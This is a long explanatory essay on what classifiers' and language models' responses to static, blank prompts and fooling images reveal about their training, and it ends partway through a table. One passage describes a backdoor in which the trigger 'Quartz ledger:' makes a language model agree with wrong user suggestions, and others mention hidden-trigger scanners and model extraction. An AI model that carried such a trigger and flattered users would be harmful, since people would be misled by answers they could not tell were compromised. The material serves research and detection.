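# What a trained model's responses to meaningless inputs reveal about what it has learned

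## What counts as a meaningless input, and why the response can carry information

A meaningless input is one that a person would say has no content and no correct answer, such as a square of static, an unreadable string, a silent recording or a blank prompt. Trained models still respond to these inputs. An image classifier will label static, and a language model will write pages from a blank prompt. Training shaped the weights that produce these responses, so researchers use the responses as evidence of what a model has learned. The practice began with noise experiments in vision science and has since spread to image classifiers, language models and agents. However, training data usually contains nothing like static, so a model's response to it may show only how the model happens to extrapolate.

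An older name for such inputs is "rubbish class" examples. An appendix to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses the term for degenerate inputs that a person would not put in any of the training categories, and counts any confident label on them as an error. It is harder to determine whether such an error also reveals something about what the model has learned.

### From input to response

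A classifier takes in a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) and chooses among fixed options. In a neural network the numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a table of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear rule, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The intermediate numbers are activations. The last layer produces one raw score per option, the logit, and a formula called the softmax turns the K logits into probabilities:

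p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Confidence is the largest of these probabilities. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, it is about 0.67. Doubling all three logits raises it to 0.87, and multiplying them by ten raises it above 0.999. Anything that widens the gaps between logits therefore raises confidence, whether or not the input looks like the winning category. Because the probabilities must sum to one, a classifier with no "none of these" option divides all the probability among its categories even when the input is static.

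A language model does much the same over a vocabulary. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents it. The layers turn the sequence into one logit for every vocabulary entry. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) puts typical vocabularies at 32,000 to over 128,000 entries. The softmax turns the logits into a distribution over the next token. A program draws one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This loop doesn't require a topic, so a start-of-text marker alone is enough to produce a first token and eventually a page of text.

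### What training fixes and what it leaves open

Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs on the training examples are from the desired ones. An input unlike any of those examples adds nothing to the loss, so training never directly corrects the response to it. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well but produce different outputs on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this underspecification. In its stress tests, models that did equally well on ordinary held-out data performed differently, though their training differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets, among other things, a network's starting weights.

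Models that give similar answers to real questions can differ much more on nonsense. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, trained five question-answering models on the same data with the same settings, varying only the seed. They measured agreement between the models' answers by F1, which scores word overlap from 0 to 100. Agreement between pairs of models averaged 90.4 on real questions they had not seen in training, but only 41.2 on passages and questions made of random words.

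The architecture also affects the response. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in ReLU networks confidence approaches 1 along almost every direction away from the data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each one the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. A point that moves outwards along a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there the gaps between logits grow in proportion to distance, so the softmax pushes the probability of the top class towards 1. The proof requires unbounded inputs, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum.

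Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found roughly the opposite across eight datasets of images and text. As inputs grew less like the training data, outputs drifted towards the best guess available without looking at the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each label in training. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs overlap less with the directions that the weights pick up, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate, and the biases add up to something close to that guess. Adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause errors, were among the exceptions. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes this fallback and runaway extrapolation as the same shortfall. When a network lacks evidence, it either extends its last linear piece or returns a default derived from the training data, depending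 on the architecture. The paper limits its claim about runaway outputs to regression networks (which predict a quantity instead of a category) with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers (which rescale activations to a standard range), so the claim does not cover the classifiers that Hein and colleagues studied.

Plain noise can produce both confident answers and uncertain ones that still favor a category. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested a handwritten-digit classifier on 10,000 images of static. The network gave 98.35% of them some digit with a probability above 0.5, at an average confidence of 92.8%. Replacing the softmax with ten independent yes-or-no outputs cut that share to 68%. In *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018), a classifier with 1,000 categories was unsure about noise but still favored "kite", giving it an average probability of 0.084, compared with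 0.001 for an even split. This preference might reflect something about photographs of kites, but it might equally be an accident of the weights, and we can't tell which from the probability alone.

Accidents of that size can occur even before training. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, passed photographs of cats and dogs through small untrained networks. With one choice of components, the networks usually split the photographs evenly between the two classes. With ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each neighbourhood, they most often put all the photographs in one class, and which class depended on the random starting weights.

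Some meaningless inputs resemble those a model was trained on. If a developer put a start-of-text marker before each training document, the marker is one of the most familiar inputs the language model has, and training directly constrains the response, which should resemble the opening of a document. Later training as a chat assistant changes that response. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared 50 completions of each of eight vague prompts from a model before and after such training, and found that the chat version kept to a much narrower set of topics.

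### The bridging assumption

A model's response to static reflects its learned weights, its architecture and chance. To treat the response as evidence of what the model has learned, a researcher has to assume that the mechanisms that produced it also operate on real inputs.

A network applies the same weights to meaningless inputs as to natural ones, but it may not process them in the same way. A ReLU network applies a different linear function in each region of input space, depending on which units the input switches on, and static can fall in a region that no photograph ever enters. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested images optimised to excite a chosen unit and found that ordinary, unmanipulated networks process them along largely different paths from natural images. This is strong evidence against taking for granted that networks process meaningless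 and natural inputs alike. The result does not automatically extend to random noise or blank prompts, which are not optimised to excite a unit, so each kind of probe needs its own check.

### What the probes look for

Many probes are used to find features, which are patterns in the input that a model has learned to detect and use. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of one unit that responds to paws and another to wings.

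A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about. If most of the cows in a photograph collection stand on grass, a classifier can score well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach, as *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed formal definition of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a fairly clean one, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part and defines shortcut learning as reliance on the spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none.

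A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a specific pattern, the trigger, is present. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example. A developer trains a language model to name the capital of Peru correctly even if the user suggests Quito. An attacker then adds training examples that begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and reward agreement with whatever the user suggested. The model then follows wrong suggestions almost every time the phrase is present. Its accuracy without the phrase stays at about 0.88, so ordinary testing would not reveal the trigger unless the tester guessed it.

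The tests a prober can run depend on their access to the model. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, as any customer of an online chatbot can. White-box access adds the weights and activations, as with a model that anyone may download. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for partial access between the two, which includes seeing sampling probabilities. By that definition, reading a model's confidence on static takes slightly more than black-box access, although Krishna and colleagues call a service black-box even when it returns probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, for an investigator who has logs and system prompts but sees none of the model's internals.

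The probes themselves differ mainly in how someone makes the input.

| Source of the input | Examples | Usual target |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Pixel static, random words | Features, default behaviour |
| Removal of content | A photograph without its object, a question without its passage, a near-empty prompt | Shortcuts, training data |
| Optimisation | Fooling images, which a classifier labels with high confidence though people see nothing in them; patterns that excite one unit | Features, planted triggers |
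| Neglected vocabulary | Glitch tokens, entries that were rare or absent in training and cause abnormal responses | Gaps in training data |

The same kind of meaningless input can be used to look for different things. Sampling from a language model without a prompt can show which topics it favours. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a scanner that uses the same procedure to look for triggers, because the model may have memorised the poisoned phrase and may produce it unprompted.

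The source of an input also affects how to interpret the response. An optimised input is extreme because a search kept whatever raised the chosen score. An emptied input usually keeps some content, such as a background or half of a question, and the model may be responding to that. If a system still scores well on what is left, the first explanation to consider is a flaw in the benchmark. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) draws that conclusion about its tests on a fake-news collection, including some that used only the articles' metadata.

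### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who reports a model's striking response to nonsense may be claiming that the response is reproducible, that it carries information about training, or that it shows what the model relies on in normal use. These claims require different evidence.

Reproducibility is the easiest to establish, but by itself it implies little. Francazi and colleagues' untrained networks have learned nothing, yet they put the same photographs in the same class on every run. It also matters what the experimenter repeats. A response may persist with a fresh sample of noise but disappear when someone retrains the model from another seed, as the disagreements among Krishna and colleagues' five models suggest.

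To show that a response carries information about training, a researcher has to rule out the architecture and starting weights as its cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture and randomised weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scans found regions that responded to human emotions. Several popular methods for explaining networks fail similarly, returning plausible explanations for untrained networks.

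In one experiment, a network's responses to random noise contained a good deal of information about its training, in a form that only a closely matched network could use. Li and colleagues trained a "teacher" network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it some extra outputs that had no task. They then trained a "student" only to reproduce those extra outputs on random noise. The student saw no digits or labels during training, yet it classified real digits with 75.16% accuracy when it started from the same initial weights as the teacher. When it started from different weights, its accuracy was 9.52%, about the same as guessing.

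Krishna and colleagues got a related result without matched task training. They sent random word sequences to a model that classified the sentiment of sentences, and trained a copy on its answers. The copy scored 90.1% on real sentences, against 93.1% for the original. The copy started from a public language model already trained on ordinary text, so the random words may not have supplied all of its ability.

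A response to a meaningless input can carry information about training without showing how the model handles normal inputs. If a classifier falls back on label frequencies when it receives noise, as Kang and colleagues found, the response reflects the training set but doesn't reveal any feature that the classifier uses on a photograph. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a parallel distinction for activations, between what a network encodes and what it uses. Claims about use need evidence from real inputs, such as whether the label changes when the grass is removed from photographs of cows. Even an internal feature that detects an input may not control the model's response. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies backdoors that switch a model's language, some internal features picked out triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while removing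 certain others suppressed it.

Kwon and Zou's *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) bears on all three claims. They gave sixteen language models short openings with no topic. Each family of models favoured certain subjects, and the preferences held when the prompts were split at random, which supports reproducibility. Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou hypothesise, plausibly, that their training used a lot of exam data. The preferences were a poor guide to ability on real tasks. The GPT-OSS models wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of samples, the lowest rate of the four families, but their results on legal benchmarks are not necessarily worse than those of the others.

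## From the 1990s to 2019: averaging random noise to recover a classifier's template

Researchers used random noise to probe nerve cells and people decades before they tried it on artificial networks. In their method, reverse correlation, an experimenter presents many samples of noise, records the response to each, and averages the samples that produced the same response. If a system responds more often when certain pixels are bright, those pixels stand out in the average. For a system that sorts inputs into classes, subtracting the average for one class from the average for another gives a classification image, which is an estimate of the template the system compares its inputs against.

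### From nerve cells to imagined faces

A nerve cell responds with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. The spike-triggered average is the average stimulus before a spike. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, trace the method's original form to a 1968 paper by de Boer and Kuyper. Physiologists later applied it to cells in the retina and in the visual cortex of cats, as Borji and Lin recount in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019).

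Ahumada brought the idea to human vision in 1996, with a task in which observers judged whether two line segments were aligned. The method had grown out of a question about hearing, according to *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*. In a typical experiment of this kind, the experimenter adds noise to one of two signals and asks the observer which signal is present. The classification image is

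c = (n̄₁₂ + n̄₂₂) − (n̄₁₁ + n̄₂₁)

where n̄₁₂ is the average noise on trials in which the experimenter showed signal 1 and the observer answered 2. Averaging only the noise, separately for each signal, keeps the signals themselves out of the result. The bright areas of c are places where extra brightness pushed the observer towards answering 2.

Later experimenters left out the signal. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2003), observers looked at white noise and firmly believed that they saw the letter S. Reverse correlation turned their answers into a picture of the letter they had in mind. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* (Schyns, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) explains the version with faces. The experimenter tells people that half the images contain a hidden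 face, although none does. A small chance correlation between the noise and a person's remembered idea of a face is then enough to make that person report one.

Smith, Gosselin and Schyns ran the face version in 2012 on five people, who each judged more than 10,000 random black-and-white grids. They reported a face in 44% of the grids, according to Neuroskeptic's *The Hidden Face Within*. The averages showed eyes, a nose and a mouth fairly clearly for two people, less coherently for two more, and not really at all for the fifth. The faces differed from person to person, so the noise alone can't have produced them. The fifth participant's result shows that someone can report many faces without producing a legible average.

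The result also depends on the task. In *Faces in the mist*, Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011) pooled the answers of several hundred students to the same 480 images, which contained only randomly placed dark blobs. Students reported faces or letters in 32% to 36% of them. For faces, the average showed dark patches scattered across the image. When the experimenters drew an oval on every image, the average showed an arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth. Rieth and colleagues suggest that a face-like pattern can trigger a detection anywhere in the image, so averaging blurs it unless something fixes its position.

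### The linear case

For a linear classifier, we can work out what the average recovers. Suppose the classifier multiplies each pixel x_i by a weight w_i, sums the products to get w·x, and answers A if the sum is positive and B if it is negative. The noise comes from N(0, σ²I), so each pixel is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

Write ‖w‖ for the length of w and u for w/‖w‖, the direction in which w points. Any sample x then has a part along u, of size z = u·x, and a remainder perpendicular to u. Noise of this kind spreads equally in every direction, so z is normal with standard deviation σ and independent of the remainder. The answer depends only on the sign of z. The remainder therefore averages to zero in both classes, while z averages σ√(2/π), about 0.8σ, in class A and the negative of that in class B. Subtracting gives

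mean(x | A) − mean(x | B) = 2σ√(2/π) · w/‖w‖ ≈ 1.6σ · w/‖w‖

For example, if w = (2, 1, 0, −2), its length is √(4 + 1 + 0 + 4) = 3, and at σ = 1 the difference is 1.596 × (2/3, 1/3, 0, −2/3), or about (1.06, 0.53, 0, −1.06). The experimenter recovers the sign and relative size of every weight, including the zero for the pixel that the classifier ignores. Only the length of w is lost, and it doesn't affect the classifier's answers. The procedure uses only the labels, so it works with black-box access.

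This method needs many samples. If the classifier splits N samples evenly, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 2σ/√N at each pixel. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, so if all the weights are the same size, each pixel's entry in u has size 1/√784, or 1/28. The signal at each pixel is then 1.596σ/28, or about 0.057σ. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the signal requires 2/√N = 0.0057, or roughly 120,000 samples.

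More generally, reaching a relative error of ε with d pixels takes about (π/2)·d/ε² samples. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a 10% error would take about 24 million samples. The formula also helps explain why templates from human observers look so rough. Schyns and colleagues describe noise images of 32 × 43 pixels, or 1,376 in all. After 10,000 trials, the template recovered from even a perfectly consistent linear observer with equal-sized weights would have an error of nearly half the signal at each pixel.

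Psychologists have cut the number of trials from thousands to several hundred by laying the noise over a blurred face, as *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* describes. The noise only modifies a face the experimenter chose. Social psychologists use the resulting images to study stereotypes about race and gender, among other things. *Quantifying the informational value of classification images* addresses how to measure the amount of signal in them.

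### When the average is blank

Averaging does not recover w for a unit that fires when (w·x)² is large. Such a unit might detect an edge whether the light side is on the left or the right. With the same w, the input (2, 1, 0, −2) gives w·x = 9 and its negative gives −9, and both square to 81. Every sample that makes the unit fire has an equally likely negative that also makes it fire, so their average tends to zero at every pixel as the samples accumulate. Someone who saw the blank result might conclude that the unit ignores its input, though w determines every response.

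The information is still there, in how the pixels vary together. Suppose the unit fires when z is more than σ away from zero in either direction, which happens for about 32% of samples. Among those samples, the variance of z is about 2.53σ², compared with σ² for all the noise, while the variance in every direction perpendicular to u is unchanged. Subtracting the covariance matrix of all the noise from that of the firing samples leaves 1.53σ² · uuᵀ. The only eigenvector of this matrix with a nonzero eigenvalue is u, the direction along which the variance changed.

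In the example with σ = 1, the entry for the first and fourth pixels is −0.68, so when one is bright the other tends to be dark. The entries for the third pixel are all zero. Covariance analysis thus recovers w except for its sign, which makes no difference to this unit.

*Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) simulates a unit of this type. The spike-triggered average had a correlation of only 0.061 with the true filter, while the leading direction from the covariance had a correlation of 0.989. Agüera y Arcas, Fairhall and Bialek also use the covariance in *Computation in a single neuron* for cases where symmetry makes the average vanish. The drawback is that the covariance matrix has many entries to estimate, with 307,720 distinct ones for 784 pixels.

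### Why the method needs noise

Sharpee and colleagues use an identity that explains both the success and the failure. For noise from N(0, σ²I) and a response r(x),

average of x·r(x) = σ² × average gradient of r(x)

The gradient lists how much the response changes when each pixel gets slightly brighter. If the response depends only on w·x, the gradient always points along w, and the average gradient is w times the mean slope of the response. A response that always rises with w·x has a positive mean slope. A squared response falls on one side of zero and rises on the other, so its mean slope is zero.

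The identity applies to any reasonably well-behaved function of Gaussian noise, including a deep network. A network's classification image therefore measures how sensitive the answer is to each pixel, averaged over static. For a linear score, that sensitivity is the same for every input, so a template from static also applies to photographs. A ReLU network's sensitivity varies across input space, so the average over static may differ from the sensitivity on a photograph, and collecting more noise samples would not remove that difference.

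Sharpee and colleagues show that averaging natural images instead, an obvious remedy, can fail badly. They simulated a cell with a single filter and a threshold, and presented it with patches of photographs. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar brightness, which blurs the average, so they applied the standard correction for such correlations. The overlap between the result and the true filter was about 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match, even though they used the cell's exact firing probabilities, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. The correction did recover the filter when they used Gaussian noise with the same correlations between pairs of pixels.

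The corrected average fails only when the response is nonlinear and the inputs are not Gaussian. Sharpee and colleagues instead search for the direction in which the stimulus carries the most information about whether the cell fires. On photographs, their method reached an overlap of 0.92 from about 50,000 spikes. It also worked for a simulated cell that fires when either of two filters gives a strongly positive or negative result, for which the plain average is zero.

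The simple average has a firm mathematical basis on Gaussian noise, but training doesn't constrain how a model responds to such inputs. The answer would matter more on natural inputs, where the method lacks that basis for most units of interest.

### Templates from artificial networks

Boredom limits how many noise images a person can judge, but an artificial network can process millions. In a 2017 thesis, *Superstitious perception in humans and convolutional neural networks*, Laflamme gave people and AlexNet, an image classifier, the same task of detecting a target in noise. The classification images were similar, though the network responded more consistently. *Superstitious Perception* (Laflamme and Enns, 2019), a later account of this line of work, reports that cutting the network's weights to four decimal places made the classification images noticeably less clear but left the other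 analyses unchanged. How clear a template looks can evidently depend on details that matter little to the responses as a whole.

Borji and Lin applied the method more broadly, to four collections of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). For MNIST, they trained a convolutional network (which slides small filters across an image) to 99.2% accuracy. They then gave it one million white-noise images and averaged the ones it assigned to each digit.

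The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. When Borji and Lin fed the ten averages back in, the network labelled all of them correctly except the 8, which it labelled 2. An untrained network contains no information about what a 3 looks like, so these pictures carry information about training. The network also labelled most of the noise 8. Borji and Lin suggest this is because an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. That may be right, but Francazi and colleagues' untrained networks also put most of their inputs in one class, so the preference alone is weak evidence of what the network learned.

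To measure how much the averages captured, Borji and Lin used them as a crude classifier that gave each test digit the label of the average it matched best. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Templates used to classify MNIST digits | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression, a linear model | 47.6% |
| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
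| The logistic regression's own weights | 83.8% |

The averages from logistic regression did not look like digits, yet they classified almost twice as many correctly as the recognisable ones did, so how familiar a template looks is a poor guide to how much it captures. This weakens Borji and Lin's suggestion that convolutional networks may extract features as human vision does, since they base it on the resemblance. The gap between 47.6% and 83.8% is less surprising than it seems, because the derivation above covers only two classes. With ten, a sample counts as a 3 only if the score for 3 is higher than the other nine, so the average mixes the weights for 3 with those for the other digits.

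On CIFAR-10, the network's averages did not resemble the classes, but they still classified 23.71% of test images correctly. Borji and Lin think the lack of resemblance may be because objects in CIFAR-10 are less well aligned within their images than digits and clothes. Rieth and colleagues' scattered faces fit that explanation.

Two of their results are relevant to whether the network uses the same features on real inputs. In one experiment, they trained a network to separate two digits, such as 1 and 7, and ran about 10 million trials with different mixtures of digit and noise. The template from pure noise was fainter than the one from images that were 30% digit, but it looked similar. This is encouraging, although the similarity was judged by eye and the task was very easy.

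The second result points the other way. Borji and Lin compared the CIFAR-10 network's average activations for noise assigned to a class with those for real images of the class. The two were very similar in the last layer and less so in earlier ones. As Borji and Lin recognise, the similarity in the last layer is close to guaranteed, because noise has to match the learned weights there to get the label. Since the activations differ more in earlier layers, the network may arrive at the label differently for noise than for real images.

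The templates had some practical uses. Borji and Lin, who call them bias maps, blended them into real digits to push the network towards a chosen answer. This attack was weak, since a blend of 80% template and 20% digit worked only 21% of the time, but it needed access only to the labels. The templates also showed where the experimenters had added a small patch to training images, an early case of using noise to test for backdoors.

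To reduce the number of samples, they replaced white noise with random mixtures of edge-like patterns fitted to the training images. This raised the accuracy of the MNIST templates to 35.5%, but the CIFAR-10 templates had an accuracy of 21.67%, slightly lower than with white noise. About 100 samples from a briefly trained image generator were enough to produce digit-like averages, but these samples already contained faint digits. If a classifier sorts faint 3s from faint 5s, the averages will look like 3s and 5s whatever features it used.

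### Larger and more recent models

The method did much worse on ImageNet. Borji and Lin gave one million structured noise images to pretrained networks. Templates from the best of these, ResNet152, classified 0.18% of images correctly, against 0.1% for chance, and the network assigned no noise images to 564 of the 1,000 classes. Two other networks put all million samples in a single class, so there were no templates for other classes to compare. The test was not fair, because the noise images were much smaller than the photographs these networks had been trained on (32 × 32 pixels instead of 224 × 224). Borji and Lin expected more samples to help. But they may not help much if, as Schyns and colleagues argue, the features of natural images are dense clusters of correlated pixels, which independent random pixels almost never form.

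Recent studies of multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, have used noise for other purposes. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) borrows from human vision experiments, presenting filtered noise to models at controlled levels of contrast and detail to measure what they can detect. It uses 25 random samples per condition to reduce the effect of variation between images, but does not average them into a template.

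*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) suggests a further difficulty. In Qwen2.5-VL, a model of this type, final-layer activations were about the same with a noise image as with no image, while real images shifted them much more. If noise barely affects a model, its answers will contain little for averaging to recover. Reverse correlation can detect very small effects, so this result does not rule it out, but it could require an enormous number of samples.

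## 2014 to 2023: images that mean nothing to people but fool classifiers

Researchers who feed a network random noise can't control which labels it gives, and some classes may never come up, as Borji and Lin found with ImageNet. They can instead choose a label and search for an image that receives it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, did this for every class in MNIST and ImageNet. They found images that people could not recognise but that the networks labelled with near certainty, and called them fooling images.

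### Three ways to make a fooling image

The MNIST network was LeNet, which has an error rate of 0.94% on real digits. The ImageNet network was a version of AlexNet, whose top prediction is wrong for 42.6% of photographs. Most of the fooling images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. If the new image gets a higher confidence score for a class than that class's current best image, it replaces that image. The algorithm needs the network's confidence scores but not its weights.

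Nguyen and colleagues ran the algorithm with two ways of representing an image. In the direct encoding, the algorithm changes individual pixel values, starting from random noise, and the results look like static. In the indirect encoding, it evolves a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The network's units apply functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so its pictures tend to have symmetry and repeated shapes. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used such networks to breed pictures that both people and AlexNet could recognise, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable images too.

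On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that looked nothing like handwritten digits. The direct encoding did worse on ImageNet, where its median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though it reached at least 99% for 45 classes. The pattern-generating networks reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, close to AlexNet's median confidence of 86.7% on photographs it labels correctly.

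The third method, gradient ascent, needs the network's weights, unlike the other two. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the confidence for a chosen class, adjusts all the pixels to raise that confidence, and repeats. Starting from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise added, it produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence for each of 20 example classes. The direct encoding therefore probably did poorly on ImageNet more because its search was weak than because AlexNet was hard to fool. Penalising extreme pixel values or blurring the image at each step made the results more recognisable, and later work on feature visualisation developed this approach much further.

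### What the patterns suggest about features

Many of the evolved patterns make some sense once you know the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" has orange against blue, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Across 50 independent runs on MNIST, images labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to find features that distinguish a class from the others, and gains little from adding the class's other typical features.

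Within a run, closely related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, got similar images. A separate run produced different images for the same lizards, which suggests that AlexNet had learned several distinguishing features for each class and that each run found only some of them.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the repetition in the images affected the classifiers' confidence, since a pattern-generating network would tend to repeat things anyway. When they removed some of the copies by hand, confidence in many cases fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. A classifier that had learned the overall structure of a fox should instead lose confidence when shown many pairs of ears, because a photograph of a fox doesn't contain them. The researchers conclude that the classifiers tend to learn small and medium-sized parts rather than the global structure of objects.

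The researchers evolved images on one network and showed them to another to find out whether both had learned the same features. Two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, and two such LeNets agreed on 46.0%. Agreement was lower between different architectures. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of AlexNet's. With 1,000 classes, even 17.3% is far above chance. Confidence transferred much less well than labels. Both AlexNets were at least 99% confident in the same label for only 6.1% of the images.

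One remedy is to retrain the network with an extra class for fooling images. This failed on MNIST, where evolution produced new fooling images after each retraining, and the median confidence was still 99.15% for the fifteenth network. On ImageNet, adding 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures to the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of a pattern-generating network rather than meaningless images in general.

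### Extrapolation as an explanation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which appeared in the same month, gives a more mundane explanation. Networks made mostly of linear parts tend to give more extreme scores the further an input lies from the training data. Hein and colleagues later proved this kind of extrapolation for ReLU networks.

Suppose an image produces logits of 2 and 0 for two classes. The confidence for the first class is

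exp(2) / [exp(2) + exp(0)] = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 88%

If we multiply every pixel by five and the logits grow in proportion, the logits become 10 and 0, and the confidence becomes 1 / [1 + exp(−10)], or about 99.995%. The second image has the same pattern as the first with five times the contrast. The network's confidence rises from fairly high to almost 100%, even though the second image contains no further evidence for the class.

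Hein and colleagues tried this on real networks. They took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for their MNIST network and 8.1 for their CIFAR-10 network. This made many pixels brighter than an image file allows, so the researchers also cut the values back to the permitted range. Confidence was still above 95% for 98.7% of the MNIST images and 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 images. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to images because pixel values are limited, but that limit gave these networks very little protection against overconfidence.

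*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports several results that support this account. A purely linear classifier, which has no hidden layers to build complex features, gave a digit label to 59.8% of images of static with a probability above 0.5. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, gave no image a label with that much confidence. On CIFAR-10, a small dataset, the long evolutionary searches used by Nguyen and colleagues were unnecessary. Adding a single gradient step to an image of static gave it a chosen label 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. The paper attributes the rich structure of the evolved images to the search procedure, since unstructured images can cause the same errors.

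I think that objection is only half right. (The half that is right concerns style.) 

A pattern-generating network produces symmetry and repetition whichever class the search targets, so those properties reveal little about AlexNet. But the search procedure has no information about baseballs or remote controls, so if red stitching appears for "baseball" and a grid of buttons for "remote control", the difference must come from AlexNet's scores. Extrapolation explains why high confidence is so easy to reach, but not why particular patterns reach it.

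*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives a reason to distrust the labels that networks assign to plain noise. Among the static images that its main MNIST network confidently mislabelled, 45.3% were labelled 5 and none were labelled 8. This undercuts Borji and Lin's explanation that their own network favoured 8 because of the shapes of digits. The two experiments used different networks and may have used different noise, but that explanation should have held for both.

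Hein and colleagues also showed that training can change the response to noise almost independently of performance on photographs. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on ordinary images mixed with noise images, and for the noise the target was equal confidence in every class. Average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten classes, while the error rate on photographs stayed at 8.87%. A search starting from noise could still find images that got 98.5% confidence. When they also trained against the results of such searches, this confidence fell to 11.2%, and the error rate on photographs was 8.44%. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the networks used the same features. But training removed nearly all of the network's confidence on noise without making it less accurate on photographs, so that confidence can't be a necessary by-product of what makes the network accurate.

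The linear explanation is weaker for adversarial examples, which are real images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to switch the classifier's label. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed networks' outputs along straight lines from real images and found that the outputs changed less linearly in adversarial directions than in random ones. This is evidence against the linear explanation near real images, but it doesn't affect Hein and colleagues' theorem, which concerns inputs far from those images.

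### Features that people do not use

The main rival to extrapolation is that the networks are detecting something real that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make this case for adversarial examples. They treat a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

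average of y·f(x) > 0

so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but fails this second test. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

Their key experiment used training images that look mislabelled. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, chose a different class, such as "cat", and altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the photograph as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although to a person it was still plainly a dog. They built whole training sets this way, trained new networks on them, and tested those networks on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

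| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
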